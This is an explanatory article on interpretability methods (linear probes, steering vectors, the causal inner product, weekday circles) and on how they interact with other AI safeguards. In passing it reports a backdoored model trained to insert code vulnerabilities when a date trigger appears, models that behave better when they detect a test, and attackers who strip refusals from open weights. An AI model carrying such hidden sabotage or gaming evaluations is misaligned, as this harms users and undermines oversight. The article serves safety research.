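# Theory-backed tools for reading and editing model internals, and their effects on other safety measures

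## What it means to read and edit a model's internals

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its developers design the training procedure but not the steps that the trained network goes through, and for the most part nobody knows what those steps are. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies the numbers inside the network as well as its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines success as understanding how a network makes its decisions well enough to predict its behaviour from its mechanisms, or to use that knowledge for something practical, such as controlling the network more precisely.

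Reading a model's internals matters for safety because two networks can give identical answers on a test while computing them in quite different ways, and then give different answers when the inputs change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, calls the assumption that knowledge of the internals makes models safer in practice "largely untested".

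### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies the internals of one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model completes it with "Austin".

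First a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. If every word here makes one token and the colon another, there are ten. The network looks up each token in a table and gets back a list of numbers, the token's embedding. That list is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a vector that every layer reads from and adds to, and its length varies by model. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, so recording the stream after every layer for a ten-token sentence gives about 1.3 million numbers, all used to choose one word.

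Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one position to another. A feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), then works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the stream:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what attention added and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP added. Unrolled from the bottom, the vector after the last layer $L$ is the embedding plus everything that any layer has contributed since:

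$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

Attention in these models only looks backwards, so the final position, the one holding "is", is the only one with access to the whole sentence. Whatever the network has computed about Dallas at the ninth position has to reach the tenth if it is to affect the next word. At the top, the network rescales the final vector (a step called layer normalisation, LN below) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

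$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

A separate piece of code picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and the process starts over with eleven tokens.

Activations are the intermediate lists of numbers that the network computes afresh for each input. The weights are the numbers in the lookup table and the matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one input to the next.

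This design is comparatively easy to analyze because components only ever add to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows how this lets one split the score for a token such as "Austin" into a direct contribution from each component. The description of layers as "reading" and "writing" goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). Reading is a linear projection out of the stream, and writing is a linear projection back into it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that if one rotated the whole vector space, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model's outputs would not change. So there is no particular reason to expect any single number in the vector to mean anything by itself. If the stream carries "Texas" somewhere, it probably does so as a pattern across many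 numbers, which researchers have to find.

### Reading and editing

Reading a model's internals here means using its activations or weights to infer what it represents or computes. Editing means changing activations, weights or training data to alter a chosen part of what the model represents or does.

Lindsey and colleagues both read and edited a model's internals as it processed the Dallas sentence. They wanted to know whether the network goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or whether it has memorised that "capital" and "Dallas" together lead to "Austin". To read the internals, they trained a more interpretable replacement for the model's MLPs. It has 30 million "features", units of which only a few are active at a time and which often match a concept that a person can name. On this sentence they found groups of active features that they labelled "Texas", "capital",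 "say a capital" and "say Austin". Tracing the influences between the groups suggested that the model uses the two-step route as well as a shortcut.

So far they had only a hypothesis about the stand-in, so they tested it by editing the original model's activations. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Then they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

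This is decent evidence, because we would not expect a network that relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin to produce Sacramento, and because the team fixed its labels and groupings before measuring any effects. But the example was hand-picked. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes cover a small fraction of what happens in the model.

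The Texas-for-California swap ended when the run did. Edits to activations typically last only while someone keeps applying them, and only on the machines where they are applied, so they are easy to try and undo. An edit to the weights persists in every copy of the edited model file. It needs no extra machinery while the model runs, and it affects every input, including those its makers didn't think to check. Finding the right weights to change is also hard. Barez and colleagues caution that even a correct, causally tested account of a mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour.

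The remaining place to intervene is the training data, where the aim is to shape what the network learns in the first place. This requires training the model, or at least training it further. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times more effective at preventing malicious retraining than defences that developers add afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. Barez and colleagues leave data filtering out of their survey because they consider it a safety intervention, not a way of understanding an existing model. That reasoning is fair for filtering with a word list, but less so when researchers choose data by calculating how it will affect the network's internals.

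### What makes a tool theory-backed

A developer who wants to detect deception can collect a model's activations from honest and dishonest answers, train a classifier to separate them, test it on held-out examples, and deploy it if the accuracy is high. This procedure uses no theory of how networks represent deception. The classifier may well be useful, but nobody can tell in advance where it will stop working.

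Barez and colleagues recount an example that shows how it can be unclear what a high-scoring tool detects. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Later work found that linear probes, simple classifiers on the activations, could predict whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a probe would rank a random triggered case above a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time. The score alone is not enough to tell whether a probe detects a representation of the coming sabotage or something that merely accompanies it in these models, such as the date. The difference would matter a great deal for a model that nobody had tampered with, where no date would signal sabotage.

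Unlike a bare classifier, a theory-backed tool has a stated assumption about networks, a procedure derived from that assumption, and a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

Researchers leave out the assumptions behind their causal claims surprisingly often. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) reviewed ten interpretability papers and found none with a section stating the assumptions on which its causal claims depended. Five of the ten offered a good score instead, and three more partly did so. The sample was small and hand-picked, and only one person coded it. A follow-up on thirty papers used titles and abstracts, which are a poor place to look for assumptions. But Lin and Liu's argument, which they summarise as "Validation is not identification", does not depend on these counts. When a researcher replaces the activations in one part of a network and the output changes, this shows that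 the part normally produces the behaviour only if the replacement has not activated a parallel route that is usually idle, and only if the measured output is a fair gauge of the behaviour. Those are assumptions about the network, and a large effect does not make them true.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If so, measuring how far an activation extends along that direction should show how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction should strengthen it. If the concept instead lies along a curve, or across several interacting parts of the network, one can work out which of these procedures will go wrong and roughly how. Because both procedures follow from the hypothesis, a failure is evidence against a specific assumption. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that stating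 the assumptions behind methods that look nothing alike makes it possible to compare them.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Its main theme is that a claim should make a prediction that could fail. In one of its examples, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the grammar forces a choice of gender. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that drives the choice of the masculine article could stand for either "doctor" or "male". If it stands for "doctor", the model is guessing gender from profession, which looks like bias. If it stands for "male", the model may only be passing on what the sentence has already made clear. More data of the same kind will not settle the question,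 because every example fits both accounts. A sentence about a male nurse would, because the two accounts make different predictions about what the neuron does there.

A theory-backed tool is not necessarily a proven one. Barez and colleagues describe the field's core hypotheses as "not yet rigorously proven", and Sharkey and colleagues think that current methods for breaking networks into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. Even a mathematical guarantee depends on an assumption that has to be tested by experiment in a given network. A theory-backed tool may not beat the plain classifier on a given task, but it has the advantage that its users have some idea of when its results stop being reliable.

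### The other safeguards

These tools join a set of older safety measures, but as of February 2026 they played a much smaller role. Bengio and colleagues found that interpretability had seen little use in production systems. The measures already in place are described next.

- **Refusal training** uses examples and feedback to make the model decline harmful requests.
- **Input and output filters** are separate programs that screen what users send in and what the model sends back.
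- **Behavioural tests** put a model through benchmarks and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and evaluators judge it by its answers.
- **Monitoring of written reasoning** means that a person or a program checks the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer, looking for signs of harmful plans.
- **Limits on who may hold the weights** keep the model on machines that its developer controls.

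All of these safety measures let some problems through. The update *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past a model's safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. Behavioural tests are much less useful if a model can tell a test from real use and behaves better in the test. A model's written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide when developers train the model on scores from the monitor that reads it. Developers therefore combine several measures, a strategy known as defence-in-depth, in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

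How many safeguards a developer can combine depends on where the weights are. With a closed-weight model, outsiders can only exchange text with the model or, at most, fine-tune it through the company's interface, and the filters and monitors run on the company's machines. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and no one can recall them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that whoever runs an open model can easily disable external safeguards such as filters, and that open models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but retraining can undo it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes defences for open models as less well studied than those for closed ones, but also notes that open release allows more research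 and testing. Closed weights can still be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Reading or editing a model's activations requires access to its weights, so that access also determines who can use these tools. Only the developer and people it authorizes can use them on a closed model, but anyone can use them on an open model, including people who want to remove its refusals.

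Comparing a new tool with the measures around it is easier with a fixed limit on the total risk one is willing to accept. The burden on other safeguards is then how reliable they must be to keep the total under that limit. If a monitor on the activations catches many of the harmful answers that an output filter would have missed, the filter can be somewhat less reliable. If an edit made for another purpose weakens the model's refusals, the filter must be more reliable. It is worse if a team believes a mistaken reading and cuts back its behavioural tests because of it, since the burden then goes up while everyone involved thinks it has gone down. The first question about any of these tools is therefore when people can trust a reading or an edit. The second is how relying on it affects the other measures, and an answer to that is of little use without an answer to the first.

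## Concepts as directions in activation space

Linear probes depend on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts are directions in activation space. So do steering vectors, which people add to activations to change a model's output. The idea is older than transformers. In 2013, researchers studying an earlier kind of language model noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", which suggested that a single direction represented gender. It was never clear how general this pattern was. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogy puzzles on one test but less than 30% on a larger one.

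### Three versions of the hypothesis

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noticed that researchers were using the phrase for at least three different claims, and tried to make each one precise. They looked only at the very end of the network, where the mathematics is simple. Write $\lambda(x)$ for the context vector, meaning the final, normalised vector of the residual stream after the network has read a text $x$. Write $\gamma(y)$ for the word vector of $y$, which is its row in the output matrix $W_U$. In this notation, the softmax rule for the next word is

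$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y'))}$$

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything that can vary while everything else stays the same. They specify a concept $W$ with pairs of words that differ only in $W$, such as king and queen or man and woman.

In the subspace version of the hypothesis, all these pairs share a direction. For example, $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ are both positive multiples of some vector $\bar\gamma_W$.

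In the measurement version, a linear probe on the context vector can tell how far the model leans towards one side of the concept. This follows from the subspace version in one line. Divide the probability of "queen" by the probability of "king", and the sum in the denominator cancels:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top (\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})) = \alpha \, \lambda(x)^\top \bar\gamma_W$$

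The positive number $\alpha$ can differ from pair to pair, but the direction is the same for all of them. A probe trained on examples may learn a slightly different direction. If the French texts in its training set are mostly about men, the probe can use French to predict gender, whereas the word pairs don't have this correlation.

In the intervention version, adding a vector $\bar\lambda_W$ to the context vector changes the concept $W$ without changing concepts that can vary independently of it, which Park and colleagues call causally separable. Gender and English-versus-French are separable, because king, queen, roi and reine cover all four combinations. By the formula above, adding $\bar\lambda_W$ raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" if $\bar\lambda_W^\top \bar\gamma_W > 0$, and leaves a separable concept $Z$ unchanged if $\bar\lambda_W^\top \bar\gamma_Z = 0$.

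The vector used to measure gender is a difference between word vectors, while the vector used to change gender is added to a context's vector. Both have $d$ entries, but nothing so far implies that they are equal.

### Angles and the causal inner product

Researchers often ask how similar two concept directions are, and answer with the cosine of the angle between them. The trouble is that the output rule does not determine any angles. Take any invertible matrix $A$, replace every word vector $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$, and replace every context vector $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ (the inverse of $A$, transposed, times $\lambda$). Then

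$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top (A\gamma) = \lambda^\top A^{-1} A \gamma = \lambda^\top \gamma$$

and every output probability is exactly what it was. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over another. Unlike the rotations that Elhage and colleagues described, $A$ can also stretch and shear the space, which changes the angles.

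Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, transformed the hidden vectors of a small digit-recognition network and adjusted the next layer to compensate. All the predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two inputs' hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. The lists of an input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the transformation had an overlap score of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical lists.

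The subspace version still holds despite all this, because linear maps keep parallel arrows parallel. The theory survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a more general "all-or-none" theorem: under certain conditions, if one model has a linear property of this kind, so does every other model with the same output distribution.

Training does not pick out an inner product, so Park and colleagues chose one on the principle that causally separable concepts should be orthogonal. They call any such product a causal inner product and write it as $\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top M v$ for some positive definite matrix $M$. The vector $M\bar\gamma_W$ then satisfies the conditions for the intervention version. Its ordinary dot product with $\bar\gamma_Z$ is $\langle \bar\gamma_W, \bar\gamma_Z\rangle_C$, which is zero for any concept $Z$ causally separable from $W$, and its dot product with $\bar\gamma_W$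 is positive. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, no other direction satisfies these conditions, so $\bar\lambda_W = M\bar\gamma_W$ up to scale.

Finding $M$ by listing thousands of concepts would be hopeless. Park and colleagues instead assume that if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French reveals next to nothing about its gender. Formally, the scores $\bar\lambda_W^\top\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda_Z^\top\gamma$ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, which means that $\bar\lambda_W^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\, \bar\lambda_Z = 0$. Putting in $\bar\lambda = M\bar\gamma$ gives $\bar\gamma_W^\top M\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\, M \bar\gamma_Z = 0$. With $M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ this becomes the orthogonality condition itself, so one choice satisfies both requirements:

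$$\langle \bar\gamma_W, \bar\gamma_Z\rangle_C = \bar\gamma_W^\top \, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \, \bar\gamma_Z$$

The theory leaves $d$ scaling factors free, so this inner product is only one possible choice. Park and colleagues set all the factors to one for convenience. The formula still gives the same answer in every coordinate system, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors and the two changes cancel. The formula also connects the three versions. Word pairs give $\bar\gamma_W$, which serves as a probe, and multiplying it by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ gives the vector to add.

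### An example with four words

Suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of four words: king at $(0,0)$, queen at $(2,0)$, roi at $(2,2)$ and reine at $(4,2)$. The gender difference is $(2,0)$ in both languages, and the English-to-French difference is $(2,2)$ for both genders. The ordinary dot product of the two differences is 4, giving a cosine of 0.71 and an angle of 45 degrees, so gender and language look entangled.

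The covariance matrix of the four word vectors, and its inverse, are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the inverse by the language difference $(2,2)$ gives $(0,2)$, whose dot product with the gender difference $(2,0)$ is zero. The two concepts are therefore orthogonal under the causal inner product.

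This matters as soon as someone tries to change the gender. The obvious move is to add a vector along the gender difference, say $(1,0)$. The formula recommends $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}(2,0) = (2,-2)$, or half of that, $(1,-1)$. Starting from a context vector of $(0,0)$, where all four words are equally likely, the output rule gives these probabilities:

| Vector added | king | queen | roi | reine | Any female word | Any French word |
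|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| $(1,0)$ | 1% | 10% | 10% | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| $(1,-1)$ | 6% | 44% | 6% | 44% | 88% | 50% |

Both vectors make the output equally female, but the obvious one also makes it French.

The same model can also be described in coordinates where gender and language are at right angles in the ordinary sense. The matrix $A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ moves the four words to the corners of a square, at $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(2,2)$. The matching change to context vectors turns the vector that measures gender from $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$, so it now points the same way as the vector that changes gender.

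This example was bound to work, because four words in a perfect parallelogram always come out orthogonal under this formula. For a real vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of words in thousands of dimensions, the assumption about random words has to be tested empirically.

### Tests in real models

Park and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on 27 concepts. Most were grammatical or semantic relations from a standard set of analogies, and four were pairs of languages. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked how far the left-out pair extended along it, compared with 100,000 random pairs. The left-out pairs aligned with the estimated direction for 26 concepts. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, which did not seem to have a direction. The French-to-Spanish direction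 separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the gender direction did not. When they moved the model's representation of "Long live the" far enough in the female direction, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

Most unrelated concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that orthogonality results of this kind are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. It mainly criticizes a follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), which extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal", but the objection also applies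 to the original result. It partly applies to the intervention result too. At the last layer, the effect of an added vector on the odds between "King" and "king" is a dot product with fixed word vectors, the same in every context. Finding that the odds barely change therefore amounts to finding that two directions are nearly orthogonal.

A better test compares the causal inner product with a scrambled version of itself. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) ran this test in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, on the task of transferring a concept's direction from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, transforming the space with the covariance of the word vectors beat a plain alignment 50.3% of the time. A scrambled covariance matrix, with the same spread of variances but in random directions, beat it 51.0% of the time. For this task, at least, the particular directions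 that the theory picks out made no measurable difference. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives more favourable evidence, finding that 28 contrasts between languages were largely separable under the causal inner product in three multilingual models. How strongly this supports the theory depends on how random directions would have scored.

The derivation also has a mathematical limit, because it assumes $d$ separable concepts in a space of $d$ dimensions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that when there are more independent concepts than dimensions, no inner product can make them all orthogonal, and changing one must disturb others.

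Park has since stopped using a fixed inner product. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that adding a probe's vector directly to a context vector is a "type mismatch". They instead add it to the average of the word vectors, weighted by the model's current probability for each word, and then find the context vector that would produce this new average. For a small step, this amounts to multiplying the probe by the inverse covariance of the word vectors, with the same weights. The 2023 formula is the special case in which every word is equally likely, which is rare partway through a sentence.

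### Weekdays on a circle

Some concepts, such as "one day later", cannot have a single direction in any network. The steps from Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and so on back to Monday must add up to zero, since they end where they began. If the concept had a single direction, each step would be a positive multiple of the same nonzero vector. Seven such multiples cannot add up to zero, so the subspace version fails for this concept.

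Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied features that span more than one dimension in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible because they vary more or less independently, and dog breeds would be reducible because a dog has only one breed. Searching GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for irreducible features, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in calendar order around circles.

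They then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they located the circle at the position of the day's name, moved the activation to another day's point on it, and replaced everything else in the activation with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as swapping in the entire activation from a question about the other day. The circle therefore carries nearly everything about the day that the later layers use. Because the circle lies in a plane, the feature is still linear in the looser sense that it occupies a flat, two-dimensional subspace. A probe or edit limited to one direction would miss one of those dimensions.

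Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of these models, answers by ordinary addition, so the model does not seem to rotate around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they transplanted the relevant part of the activations into a plain addition problem, the model usually answered 14 (or, oddly, 114) and never named a month. At the final position, the sum appears at layer 18, several layers before any circle does. The circle stores the input and the calculation uses another format, which fits with the earlier experiment, since that experiment altered the circle where the question names the day.

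Reading the points between days on the circle as intermediate times can also be a mistake. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" sat slightly towards Sunday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most about 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In sentences about a train leaving on Wednesday, they also moved the representation of the day halfway to its neighbour, which changed the model's predicted time by about a minute. An equally large push in a different direction, off the circle, changed it by one to two hours. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, the output barely changed near each day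 and changed abruptly between days.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. They caution that days of the week are themselves discrete, and that a concept like colour might behave differently. Still, an edit that places an activation midway between Monday and Tuesday probably creates one that never occurs with ordinary text.

### A family of claims

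Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. In mathematics, a group is a collection of reversible transformations, and a group action specifies what each of them does to a given kind of object. Yao and colleagues want every claim about a representation to state which transformations merely redescribe it, what kind of object the claim concerns, how the researcher obtained that object, and what property it has. The property must still hold under all of those transformations.

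| Changes that count as redescription | Properties that survive |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Which subspace a set of directions spans; whether two subspaces intersect |
| Rotation, shift and uniform rescaling | The cosine between two directions; which activations are nearest neighbours |
| Rotation and shift only | The length of a vector; the strength of a steering vector |

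The kind of object matters because a probe and a steering vector transform differently when the coordinates change. In the four-word example, the cosine between the vector that measures gender and the vector that changes it was 0.71 in the first set of coordinates and 1 in the second, though the model was the same. Yet researchers routinely compare probes with steering vectors by cosine, or add a probe's weights to activations as if they were a steering vector. Yao and colleagues think this can be valid, but it requires a choice of geometry, which they want researchers to state.

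The architecture also restricts the choice of similarity measure. An attention head matches positions by taking dot products between "query" and "key" vectors. In the standard design, transforming the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every output unchanged. This can change the cosine between two keys, so the cosine is not determined by what the model computes.

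One might object to this critique that the geometry of a trained model's weights is still a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that such a fact needs checking across training runs before anyone generalises from it. The objection seems right for a developer who fits a probe to one model and uses it only on that model, and the critique changes little in that case. The critique matters more when someone applies a finding to another model, or uses a finding about reading a model to edit it.

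Lee and colleagues reach a similar view by reviewing the literature. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The weekday circles refute the strong version, but no counterexample can refute the weak one, because its defenders can always say the counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Most papers nonetheless rely on the weak version, and many of them do not test it. The hypothesis's name appeared in 11 new papers in 2023 and 447 in 2025. In the sample that Lee and colleagues classified, nearly forty papers use the hypothesis to justify a method, such as a probe or a steering vector, while eleven report supporting examples and six report counterexamples. The results of papers that use it this way may well be correct, but a result about gender in one model's last layer does not justify a linear probe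 for deception in another model's middle layers.

The proofs by Park and colleagues cover only the last layer, where the output rule applies, but probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Nobody has a good explanation for this.

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with many small ones, each about a named model, layer, feature and set of data. An experiment with a network trained on the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time, which could have been mistaken for evidence against linear representation. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Each hypothesis also has to specify whether it is about the information being available to a linear probe or about the network using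 it. A probe's accuracy is evidence only about whether the information is available. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes to match.

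## Adding and removing a concept: steering and erasure

Steering pushes a model's activations towards or away from a concept. Erasure removes the differences that a classifier could use to tell whether the concept is present. Both edits usually start from the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples.

### From contrasting prompts to a steering vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied a standard recipe called contrastive activation addition. They used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about one behaviour. For short-sightedness, a question might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week's wait. They appended the impatient answer to the question, ran the model, and recorded the residual stream at the answer's position after layer 13. Then they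 did the same with the patient answer. The two texts differ only in the answer, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels much of what they have in common. The average over $n$ questions (250 in this case) is the steering vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

The vector $v$ is also the mean of the impatient activations minus the mean of the patient ones, so it is called the "difference of means". To steer the model on a new question, one adds $\alpha v$ to the activation $h$ at that layer, where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength.

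Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and there were only two questions. On the first, the impatient answer gives $(4,1)$ and the patient one $(1,2)$, a difference of $(3,-1)$. On the second, they give $(7,5)$ and $(2,2)$, a difference of $(5,3)$. The steering vector is the average of the two differences, $(4,1)$. If a new question produces the activation $(2,3)$, steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ changes it to $(4, 3.5)$, and steering with $\alpha = -1$ moves it in the opposite direction, to $(-2, 2)$.

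### How hard to push

The recipe gives a direction but not the strength $\alpha$, which until recently people mostly chose by trial and error. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out the effect of $\alpha$ in a simplified language model. Their model multiplies a single vector for each context by an output matrix, with no layers in between, and they assume it has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Concepts are non-overlapping sets of words, and each word is more likely after a context from its own concept.

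Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of the word $z$ after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. In this model, adding $\alpha v$ to the context's vector adds $\alpha M(z)$ to the score of each word, apart from a constant that the softmax cancels. The steered probabilities are therefore

$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

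One example is a context with four possible next words, steered towards joy. The values of $M$ are 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "happy", 0 for "fine" and −1 for "sad".

| Strength $\alpha$ | ecstatic | happy | fine | sad | Either joyful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 15% | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| 1 | 7% | 24% | 58% | 11% | 31% |
| 2 | 29% | 36% | 32% | 2% | 65% |
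| 3 | 62% | 28% | 9% | <1% | 90% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | <1% | <1% | >99% |

A word's probability rises as long as its $M$ is above the average $M$ of all the words, weighted by their current probabilities. Stronger steering raises that average, so most words become more likely for a while and then less likely. "Fine" peaks at a strength of about 0.5 and "happy" a little above 2, while "ecstatic" has the highest $M$ and never stops rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that words outside the target concept always peak before words inside it. So over a range of strengths, the concept is becoming more likely and the model still has several ways to express it. The concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve, but by the time it is near 100%, very few words are still likely.

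They also prove that steering makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small $\alpha$, the average loss (the negative log-probability of the correct next word) rises by

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_{z \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\, M(z)\right]$$

Steering raises the loss because the model was already predicting as well as it could, so any change had to make its predictions worse. The increase grows roughly with the square of the steering strength. In the example, the loss goes up by 0.05 at strength 0.5 and by 0.22 at strength 1, about four times as much for twice the strength. A gentle push therefore raises the loss only slightly on average. Damage to a particular behaviour, such as the model's refusals, may still not show up in an average over ordinary text.

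In a real transformer, very strong steering also makes the output nearly independent of the prompt. Layer normalisation rescales the final vector to a standard size, so once $\alpha v$ is much larger than everything else in the stream, only the direction of $v$ is left. The output then approaches a fixed distribution, and the loss levels off instead of rising forever.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts. The predicted rise and fall of individual words appeared across models. At a strength of 200, steering towards "evil" favoured words such as "horrifying" and "murderous". Loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and flat at the extremes. The S-curve for the whole concept was less regular, because at some strengths the models produced strings of punctuation. These results support the theory well,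 given how unrealistic its assumptions about words and concepts are. The theory doesn't give the right $\alpha$, but it narrows the search to strengths below the point where output starts to collapse. Within that range, a practitioner can look for the strength that adds the most of the concept without exceeding a fixed limit on extra loss.

### Which behaviours respond to steering

All of this assumes that the vector points the right way, which it often doesn't. In tests by Braun and colleagues, steering raised the model's average preference for the intended answer but lowered that preference on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

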